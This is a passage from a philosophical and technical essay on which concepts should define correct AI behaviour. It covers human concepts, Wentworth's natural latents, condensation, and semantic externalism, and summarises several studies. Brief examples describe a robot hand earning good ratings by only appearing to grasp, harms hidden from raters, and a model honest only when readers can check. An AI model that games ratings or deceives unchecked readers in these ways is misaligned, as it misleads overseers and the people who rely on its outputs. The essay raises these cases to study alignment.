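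Those correlations rest on only four points each. The instructions also gave participants most of the joint method's assumptions by telling them that walkers might not notice the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if it seemed reachable. And everyone in the experiment agreed on what the goals were, just as Alice and her observer both know what a bakery is even if they disagree about which buildings are open. The study shows that ignoring how someone sees the world can lead to a wrong estimate of their values, but it doesn't cover the harder case in which the goal itself is a concept the observer lacks, like depression for Demski's AI.

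Ratings raise the same issue as routes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball but got a good rating because it looked as if it was holding the ball. If the developers knew the raters believed this, they could credit the rating to grasping instead of hovering.

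Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of feature strengths, λ, and how much the rater likes each feature by a list of weights, R. The outcome's true value is λ · R. The rater sees only part of what happened and forms beliefs ε about the features, so the rating is ε · R. Lang and Forré prove that developers who know λ and ε can recover the true value of every outcome if each possible λ is a weighted sum of the beliefs that raters form across everything they see. Wentworth's example of a hidden genocide violates this condition. If nothing the raters see makes them believe that people are being killed, the killing feature is zero in every ε, and the ratings fit any weight on it.

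Lang and Forré acknowledge that, in practice, nobody has a list of the features people use. The maze study avoided this problem because its designers knew in advance that the notches were the only thing a walker might miss.

### When people's concepts are wrong

Using human concepts as the standard seems to mean accepting the confused ones too. Rane and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on concept alignment, point out that Aristotle's physics used "motion" to explain changes of quality, while Newton's used it to explain the paths of projectiles. Neither theory's claims can be properly assessed in the other's terms. An AI bound to an Aristotelian's concepts seems unable to help with much physics. The moral cases are worse, since past societies have had concepts of a person that excluded slaves.

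Alice's trips suggest a partial reply. An observer can use her mistaken beliefs about the buildings to infer that she wants the bakery, then use a more accurate picture to show her the way through. But this works because the mistake isn't part of what she wants. If a goal depends on a false belief about ghosts, correcting the belief removes the goal too.

Defenders of the view can appeal to *idealised* concepts, the ones that people would use if they knew more and had thought longer. Demski, for example, proposes that the AI should start from human concepts and improve them only in ways that people would endorse. Science offers encouraging precedents. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "indivisible", but physicists kept the word after they had split the atom, and few people would say that they were then talking about something different.

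But idealisation needs a rule for telling an improvement from a mere change, and it's hard to find one that the AI can't exploit. People may end up with different concepts depending on which arguments they hear and in what order, so an AI that picks the arguments can influence the result. A rule that favoured whichever concepts best fit the facts would be harder to exploit, but the outcome would then depend heavily on the structure of the world. Adopting it therefore means partly accepting the view that alignment should target categories found in the world.

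### When people's concepts differ

The other main objection is that people's concepts differ, so there may be no single "human concept" of something. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each one a single target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln. Each participant answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" twice. Participants repeated their answers 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. But two participants picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree.

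The researchers then sorted participants into groups with a statistical model that prefers few groups but adds another when the answers differ enough to justify it. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, they borrowed a method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in an area. In its basic form, the estimate is

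S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, if 100 people fell into ten groups, four with a single member and two with a pair, the estimate would be about 14. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. The probability that two random people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

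In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features of the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers note that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

The study measured how people relate a concept to other concepts. It did not test whether they apply the word "finch" to different animals, so its numbers are easy to overinterpret. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches.

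In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate disagreement over borderline cases from real differences in concepts. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and then 684 others rated the results for six emotions. As expected, raters disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed positive or negative feelings. But they disagreed more about how happy the clearly happy faces looked than about how happy the ambiguous ones did. So clear cases don't guarantee identical judgments, although a spread of ratings may only mean that people differ over *how* happy a smiling face is.

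The word "most" is a cleaner example of people applying different thresholds. According to *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026), earlier experiments found that people require different proportions before they will say "most", and that they differ less over "more than half". The differences are systematic, so careless answers don't explain them. Suppose 55 of 100 patients improved in a drug trial. Some readers would accept "most patients improved" as an honest summary and others would find it misleading, though all could accept "more than half".

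One reply is that people only need to share concepts well enough to understand one another. Rane and colleagues observe that you may think of a red, sweet apple and a friend of a green, tart one, yet you can still talk about apples. They propose that an AI should share concepts with people at least as well as people share them with one another, and should clear up remaining differences in conversation, as people do. Psychologists could measure how much people's concepts normally overlap, which would give developers a standard based on what we expect of a reasonable person.

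How widely people share this standard depends on the group. *Alignment Games* (2026) reports that taxonomists' concepts of living things are more alike than park workers', and that learning from one's community makes concepts more coherent within that community but not across communities. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites evidence that even specialists agree poorly about what defines a concept. A shared standard is therefore safest for cases that nearly everyone classifies alike. For example, nearly everyone would probably agree that inventing a result is dishonest, but not that leaving out a rare side effect is.

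Conversation alone may not repair the remaining differences, because people often don't know they exist. Marti and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. The typical guess was about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. A user with an unusual idea of honesty is therefore unlikely to mention it. An AI would do better to show the user a few borderline summaries and ask which are acceptable.

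A third reply, which would also suit such questions, is to give each user their own standard. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats disagreement among raters as information instead of averaging it away as noise, and some of this research adapts a system's safety rules to each user. A per-user standard seems right for a request like "make the garden look cheerful", where only one person has to be pleased. Even then, that person may not have a single concept. *Centroid analysis* (2026) recounts a study of 500 Reddit users that found that word meanings differed between people, and also within the same person's writing on different topics.

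A personal standard works much less well when the result affects other people. Suppose the head of a drug company sees nothing dishonest about leaving out side effects and asks for an honest summary of a trial to give to patients. A summary without the side effects would fit the executive's concept of honesty, but the patients who rely on it would have good reason to object that this isn't what "honest" means.

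## The case for aiming at categories found in the world

The executive and the patients may never agree on what they mean by "honest", but people can settle some questions about categories by investigating the world. Many people once counted whales as fish, and biologists corrected them by studying whales. If honesty is also a real pattern in the world, the executive is wrong about it, and a capable AI might find the same pattern the patients have in mind. On this view, whether a hard case counts as honest depends on that pattern.

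### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most developed version of this view comes from Wentworth, who also posed the pointers problem. In it, an *abstraction* is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but three numbers can describe its location, three more its orientation, and a few more the lid.

Wentworth set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. The hypothesis is that (1) the physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many kinds of agents will converge on under pressure to perform well, (2) these are mostly the abstractions people already use, and (3) they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance.

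The claim about distance has some mathematics behind it. Physical things act directly only on what is near them, so any influence on something distant has to pass through everything in between. If we imagine a series of larger and larger bubbles around the bottle, whatever the bottle does to the outside world has to cross each bubble in turn, and noise wipes out some of the detail on the way. According to Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, only information that crosses the bubbles almost perfectly intact remains relevant over a very long distance. An agent that wants to predict or influence distant things has to work with that information.

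If the hypothesis is true, there is little need to choose between human and machine meaning. When a person asks an AI to plant trees, both use the same category, so judging the result by either one's concept gives the same verdict. If they disagree about a case, at least one of them has made a mistake that better information would correct. Developers would also have far fewer possible values to consider when working out what people want. Wentworth points out that people care about things like windows and trees and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields.

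An AI could share a concept with people and still not act on it, as the competent fraudster does. The hypothesis therefore bears on the standard of correctness much more than on whether the AI will meet it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The description could be wrong even if the hypothesis is true.

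### When translation is guaranteed

Two agents can make the same predictions using different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when an agent can be sure that its own latent variable is a function of another agent's, so that anyone who knew the other agent's variable could work out the first agent's.

Suppose a person and an AI both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of the gas in a sealed tank. The person's latent variable, Λₚ, might be temperature. The AI's latent variable, Λₐ, could be almost anything, subject to two conditions.

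*Agreement on observables* requires both models to give the same probability to every combination of observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | person's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | AI's model).

*Mediation* requires a latent to explain everything that links the two observations. Once we know its value, learning about one region tells us nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because earlier rolls help us predict later ones only by revealing the bias. Both Λₚ and Λₐ must satisfy mediation.

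There is one more condition, *redundancy*, which only the person's latent has to satisfy. Each observation must be enough by itself to work out the latent:

Λₚ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bike is redundant across a photograph if any small patch of the bike is enough to identify the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. Temperature very nearly satisfies both. We can measure it in either region of the tank, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

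Their first theorem is that a mediator determines a redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between two patches of the photograph, and the bike's colour is redundant across them. If Λ did not determine the colour, then for some value of Λ the bike could be either red or blue. But with Λ fixed, the patches are independent, so one patch would sometimes be red while the other was blue. Redundancy rules this out, because the two patches must always give the same colour, so Λ must determine the colour. Wentworth and Lorell put the same idea in terms of information, saying that anything the two patches share, including the colour, must have gone through the mediator.

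Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other, so they carry the same information even if the agents store it differently. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect convergence. A system that can pass only a little information between its parts should favour small mediators, and one with unreliable inputs should favour information that many inputs reveal.

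Their second theorem is that the person's latent is certain to be a function of the AI's if and only if the person's latent is natural. The "if" half follows from the first theorem, with the AI's latent as the mediator. For the "only if" half, the AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ always mediates: once we know X₁, learning X₂ gives us no more information about X₁. The person's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂ alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

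The guarantee is only that someone could, in principle, calculate the person's latent from the AI's. The AI's latent might consist of millions of numbers, and recovering temperature from them might require a complicated calculation that researchers would still have to search for, as they do with probes. Wentworth and Lorell also note that the agents would still need to work out which words refer to which latents.

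### Fuzzy concepts

Exact natural latents are rare because f₁(X₁) must always equal f₂(X₂), and that constraint must account for everything the observations have in common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors, which they measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information the observations still share once we know the latent, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one observation.

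In their worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

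Nearly fair coins account for most of this. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is close to 50/50 for roughly 6% of coins and almost certain for the rest. Once we know the bias, the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty about the majority to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. That is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias almost determines the majority.

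Everyday concepts can be much fuzzier. Suppose we ask of many summaries whether every sentence is accurate (X₁) and whether a typical reader comes away with a true picture (X₂). Each answer is "yes" half the time, and the two answers match for 90% of summaries. Every combination of answers occurs, so only a constant can be worked out with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A constant can't explain why the answers usually match, so there is no exact natural latent. The table applies Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to three approximate ones.

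| Possible latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, seeing only X₁ | Redundancy error, seeing only X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| A hidden cause that each answer reports wrongly 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.298 bits | 0.298 bits |

Knowing one answer leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is the redundancy error for the copy. The answers share the remaining 0.531 bits, and the constant explains none of them.

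Now suppose that by "honest" the person means accurate, while the AI means that the reader ends up with a true picture. Both concepts mediate perfectly, so nothing in the data shows that either is mistaken. They agree on nine summaries out of ten but disagree on cases like the executive's summary, which is accurate in every sentence but omits the side effects. People and AIs may therefore converge on fuzzy concepts closely enough for ordinary use and still have to choose a standard for the cases that people argue about.

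A concept can become less fuzzy when we group observations together. We learn little about a die's bias from a single roll, but Wentworth and Lorell note that two sets of 500 rolls should give nearly the same estimate. We might also be able to tell how honest a writer is from either of two sets of 500 of their summaries, even if we can't tell from any single summary. This suggests that "honest writer" could be a more natural category than "honest summary", though that is of little help to someone who has only one summary to judge.

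### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat, another alignment researcher, proposed a rival theory called *condensation*. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. Ordinary compression makes the whole library as short as possible, even if this scrambles everything together. Condensation keeps the total amount of text fetched low for every possible set of questions, so information that helps answer several questions is best kept in a notebook of its own.

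Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If we store each word separately, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits, although they contain only 3, because we read the topic twice. If we store the topic in its own notebook, tagged with all three words, we read only 3 bits. If we tag that notebook with only the second and third words, we read 4 bits again.

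Eisenstat proved that two sets of latents must approximately correspond if both come close to the lowest possible cost for every set of questions. In the perfect case, for any given set of tags, the notebooks in either library whose tags include that set together determine the matching collection in the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. A natural latent is a single variable, while condensation also covers models with many overlapping concepts.

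It doesn't remove fuzziness, however, because a perfect condensation also requires that we can recover each latent from any one of the answers it contributes to. The two questions about summaries fail this test by the same amounts as before. If we store the answers separately, asking both questions uses 0.531 bits more than it should. If we put the accuracy answer in a shared notebook, asking only about the reader's picture uses 0.469 bits too many.

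Eisenstat has since looked at cases where concepts correspond more loosely. One example in his *Research directions in condensation* (2026) is a random walk, which moves up or down by chance at each step. Two models might summarise the walk by recording its position at different moments. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few variables from one model are enough to estimate each variable in the other. Human and machine concepts could be related in the same way. An AI model might have no single feature for "honest" but a small group of features that together come close.

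The theory is still mostly untested. The talk abstract *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) presents the theorem as a possible explanation of why neural networks' representations partly match one another and human concepts. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. On the openings of children's stories, a method that looks for rarely active features scored better than a standard statistical method, but it scored worse when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. Kirchner did not test the claim that matters most here, that two representations that both score well contain the same concepts.

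### If the hypothesis is false

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies only to natural latents. If a human concept isn't one, an AI could predict the same observations equally well using latents from which nobody could recover the concept.

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay criticising the hypothesis, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth argues that real AIs would have little reason to avoid natural abstractions. The commenter's argument is that a system needs them to reason both efficiently and correctly. It could instead model the world in full detail, but this may take exponentially more computation or data. It could also use categories that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong.

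If this is mistaken, capable AIs could settle on other efficient and accurate ways to divide up the world. Developers could no longer assume that a system which predicts people well has a concept of honesty they would recognise. They would have to choose whose concept to use as the standard, then either translate between it and the system's own concepts or train the system on it directly.

The commenter also describes what would count against the hypothesis. If highly capable, general-purpose systems shared an environment but had different goals or constraints, and they failed to converge, it would be false. (Researchers have found similarities between neural networks, but most of those networks learned from data that people produced.)

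### Do categories depend on what you want?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that agents share abstractions mainly because the agents themselves are alike. Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. Two programs see the whole grid, have the same limited memory and can flip the colour of any square. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. The first would probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle", though nothing about the grid favours either pair.

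The essay argues that concepts also depend on an agent's senses and brain. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and no amount of teaching would give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria. The essay also argues that if the hypothesis applies only to agents with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

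Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about agents with general-purpose abilities. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but these became useful categories as our technology improved. A general agent also can't be sure what it will need to know later. It is like a player who finds out only halfway through a game how to win it, and does better by first learning whatever is likely to be useful under any rules. Narrower agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, but the commenter who appears to be Wentworth expects them to draw from the same discrete set.

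Another commenter changes the game so that both programs play on the same grid, and each has to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. The same applies to AI systems that work among people, since they can hardly predict us without learning our categories. But this change concedes part of the objection, because "edge" now counts as natural on the grounds that another agent cares about edges. By the same reasoning, human concepts would count as natural just because humans use them, which makes aiming at natural categories hard to distinguish from aiming at human concepts.

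Purposes can also play a role before the mathematics begins, because both theories need someone to specify the variables that the latents should explain. Demski prefers to think of condensation's variables as questions we are interested in, because dividing our observations into variables already involves a choice of concepts. He reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather explain how agents can share concepts without assuming one universally correct set. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which a correct set of latents exists, once the variables are fixed.

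So categories can depend on people's purposes without being arbitrary. Someone deciding whether to take a drug has particular questions about it, and there may well be a best way to organise the answers. But an executive deciding how to market the drug has different questions, and the world doesn't determine whose questions a summary of the drug should answer.

### How much the agents must already share

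The translation theorem also assumes that the person and the AI divide their observations into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them. Yet people often want an AI's help because it predicts better than they do. An AI that has learned which kinds of trial tend to exaggerate a drug's benefits will expect different results than a patient who trusts every trial would. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but their setup requires the predictions to match exactly.

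On the other hand, the two agents have to match only on the chosen observations and can disagree about everything else. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski gives scientific instrument readings as an example of variables that different agents could plausibly share. The hope is that many abstract concepts would follow from a small shared base.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific change. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that links them, then any natural latent the old theory had over those parts carries over to the new one. This would help the diamond maximizer. If its model of 1900 correctly predicted how carbon behaves in two separate experiments, and "carbon" was a natural latent between them, then its later model of nuclei and electrons would contain enough information to find carbon again.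 The programmers would still have to write a utility function that could use that information.

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, and extending the mathematics to them has been slow. Replying to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, a sceptical review by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his earlier results to finite approximations. The 2025 theorems include explicit error terms, but the two questions about summaries show that the errors can be large even when the observations agree 90% of the time.

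### Moral concepts

Most of the successful examples come from physics and statistics, and words like "honest" and "fair" may work differently. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview, with politics in mind, that social pressure makes some words bad abstractions. The executive has a motive to stretch the meaning of "honest" that hardly anyone has with "temperature".

Moral concepts also seem to change for different reasons than scientific ones. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people on different continents form similar concepts without central coordination, but that concepts split, merge and change boundaries as people find explanations that predict more. This account fits the history of "atom" and "fish" well, but it fits the history of "person" less well, since the people who argued that the word should include slaves were not mainly trying to make better predictions.

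A defender can answer that many moral concepts have a factual core. Slaveholders made false claims about what slaves could think and feel, and better information would have corrected them. It is also a matter of fact whether a writer believed a claim and whether it misled readers, and these facts help predict what the readers will do when they find out. An AI that has to predict people therefore has good reason to learn something like our category of deception. But the executive and the patients could agree on every fact about the summary, including what the writer knew and what the readers believed, and still disagree about whether leaving out the side effects was dishonest or merely brief.

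Another option is to look for the pattern in people's judgments. Suppose we show the summary to two juries of 1,000 readers each. The share of the public who would call the summary honest plays the same role here as the coin's bias in the earlier example. The two majorities will nearly always match unless opinion is almost evenly split, and an AI that can explain why the juries agree has nearly enough information to work out the majority's verdict. So there is a fact in the world about what most people would call honest, but it exists because of how people use the word. The pattern also includes any mistake that both juries make. If neither jury knows about the side effects, both will probably call the executive's summary honest, and they will agree because it looks honest.

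## The case for aiming at public meaning

If the readers on those juries later learned about the side effects, most would probably say they had been wrong to call the summary honest, not that it had been honest until they found out. So nearly everyone can make the same mistake about what a word applies to.

The public-meaning view holds that the words in a request or specification mean what they mean in the shared language, whatever the requester, the developer or the model privately associates with them. If an executive asks for an "honest" summary but sees nothing wrong with leaving out side effects, the summary still has to be honest in the ordinary English sense.

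### Meaning outside the head

The view draws on *semantic externalism*, the theory that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed it in the 1970s, largely through thought experiments.

Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart without chemistry. Before either planet had chemistry, speakers on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been using it for. When chemists later worked out what water is made of, they learned something about water without changing what the word meant.

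Kripke's best-known examples are names. Parents name a baby, their friends learn the name, and other people learn it from them. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. That description fits Gödel, who actually proved it, but when Luke repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano.

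Speakers also defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "that's a beech", they are wrong, because they use "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for. We don't treat their "beech" as a private word that covers both trees.

The idea that words have public meanings is useful for alignment because it explains how a model can misapply a word. Suppose a model labels summaries "honest" based on whether they sound likely. If "honest" has its public meaning, many of the labels are false. If it meant "sounds likely" in the model's output, all the labels would be correct, and we could object only that the model used the word in its own way.

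Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make a similar point about a stop-sign detector. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can prevent such a system from responding. Calling this a misclassification assumes that the system was detecting stop signs. If it wasn't, it may have correctly detected some complicated pattern of pixels for which we have no name.

### Can a model's words refer?

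Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained only on text may be able to use public words to refer to things, even though it has never seen an apple or met Peano. Their example is Luke, who has never met Peano either but can still produce a sentence about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The uses of the name in a model's training text go back to him too.

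They add the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to write messages using the name "Peano", most of us would accept that the messages were about Peano.

On this account, the important question is whether a model belongs to the language community, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle it. Belonging may require an intention to use words as others do. An intention as slight as a young child's could be enough, but they leave open whether models have even that.

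Cappelen and Dever don't require such an intention. They argue that philosophers built externalism around human habits such as pointing and intending, and that AI needs a more abstract version. They think looking for an output's meaning only in the network's calculations is a mistake, like looking for a banknote's value in its atoms.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. Its programmers trained it on old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", adjusting the network until its outputs matched the labels. They suggest that this training plays the role of Kripke's naming ceremony, so that the output is about being high risk.

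It is hard to settle exactly what a system's output means. Suppose a programmer wrongly labelled three safe customers as high risk. If the output means whatever the labelled cases have in common, it means something like "high risk, or one of those three", and the system is right about all three. But the system has learned three errors if the output means what the programmer intended. Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

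They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its outputs conflict with many of its original labels. It may have become better than doctors at detecting cancer, settled on a more useful medical category, or drifted to a worthless one. They suspect there may be no answer to whether its outputs are still about cancer until speakers decide how to treat such systems.

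But if the specification is "find cancer", we can judge the detector without interpreting its outputs. A better cancer detector meets the specification, but a detector of some other category doesn't, even if doctors would be glad to have it.

### Borrowing a word without intending to

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning only when someone produces them with the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions. They point out that Kripke's account also requires an intention. To borrow a name's reference, you must intend to use the name as the person you heard it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from a chain that leads to the emperor, but you aren't talking about him.

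They argue that a speaker's intentions also select among a word's public meanings. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined which meaning of "bat" applied.

Such intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has two concepts she calls "bat", and what she meant depends on which one led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything equivalent. Tokens often don't match meaningful parts of words, and training teaches a model to predict tokens, not to communicate. They also argue that "bat" has the same vector in both senses.

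That last argument is weak because it holds only for the vector that a model first looks up. Later layers give "bat" different vectors after "cricket" and after "vampire". If an intention depends on which internal concept produced a word, researchers can look for intentions inside a model. Finding separate vectors would not be enough to show an intention, though, because the vectors might track two patterns in text without representing animals or sports equipment.

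Others reply that outputs can have meaning without the model intending anything. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, though the copier has no intentions. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald have compared models to copiers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy has meaning only because copying preserves the author's words, and that a model doesn't preserve an author's words. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position, denying that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but holding that its outputs can still be true or false derivatively, because of the intentions behind the system's design.

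Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the texts we do but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. An externalist can accept the example but reject it as an argument against reference, because the two speakers in Putnam's story are also alike on the inside and their words still refer to different liquids.

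This dispute mostly makes little difference to the standard of correctness. People write requests and specifications with all the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think meaning requires, so "honest" in a request has a meaning even if the words in the output don't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that readers interpret outputs as if a competent speaker had written them. Patients will read a drug summary that way, so we can ask whether it misleads them. The dispute matters more when a model writes the specification, because there may be no speaker whose intentions determine which sense of an ambiguous word applies.

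Their examples do show that public meaning can't be the whole standard. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker means tall for his age. "Short" and "serious" also depend on a comparison, which has to come from the requester's purpose, so the dictionary alone can't settle whether a summary meets a request for "a short summary of the serious side effects."

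### Plus and quus

Public usage can set a standard only if it determines how a word applies to new cases. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke challenged this idea with what is now known as the *rule-following problem*. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses addition to explain the problem.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, *quus*:

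x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;  
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, but if you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic challenges you to find a fact about your past that makes it true that you meant plus, not to defend the arithmetic.

Even if you were always disposed to answer 125, that disposition can't by itself show that 125 is correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Barman and colleagues add that the sceptic can ask how you know your disposition is for plus rather than quus, since you have displayed it only on small numbers.

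The word "honest" raises the same problem. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of honest summaries, all written for readers who could check the original. The examples fit the rule "be honest", but they also fit "be honest when the reader can check, and otherwise say what the reader wants to hear". *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that many datasets may also fit a simple and dangerous alternative to the behaviour developers want.

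On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein holds that 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 because the person giving it belongs to a community whose members agree in their answers and correct one another. Nothing about the person in isolation makes it correct. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this view to AI and argues that a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice in which others can challenge one's answers and ask for reasons.

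A sceptic can still object that the community has made only a finite number of corrections, which also fit more than one rule. I think the best reply is that the practice continues, so people can discuss a new case when it comes up and reach a verdict. This gives us a way to settle new cases, but it doesn't guarantee that past usage had already settled them.

### Turning the problem into a test

Barman and colleagues argue that a high benchmark score doesn't show which rule a model has learned, just as your record of small sums doesn't show which rule you learned. So they tested whether models could state a rule and keep applying it as the cases became less familiar.

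For their main experiment, they paired 214 school maths problems with variants that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its variant, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. Each model solved the variant directly. It also wrote a formula for the original problem, using letters already assigned to the quantities, and then used its own formula to solve the variant. In this example, the formula is (a − b − c)d.

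The open models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of the variants right when they solved them directly, and 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. Extending the range of the numbers lowered the formula scores to 43.5% and 30.4%. Qwen3-32B had written the right formula for 191 problems. It used the formula correctly on 181 of them with ordinary numbers, but on only 90 with the extended range.

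Another experiment gave the models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. It followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 sums it got right with five-digit numbers.

In the experiment closest to Kripke's argument, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It reached 76% accuracy within that range but 0% on numbers one or two digits longer. A version with built-in information about which digits belong in the same column scored 92% within the range, 73% one or two digits beyond it, and 34% three or four digits beyond it. The finite set of training examples had left open how to extend addition to longer numbers, and the column information changed how the model did so, even though it included no procedure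 for adding or carrying.

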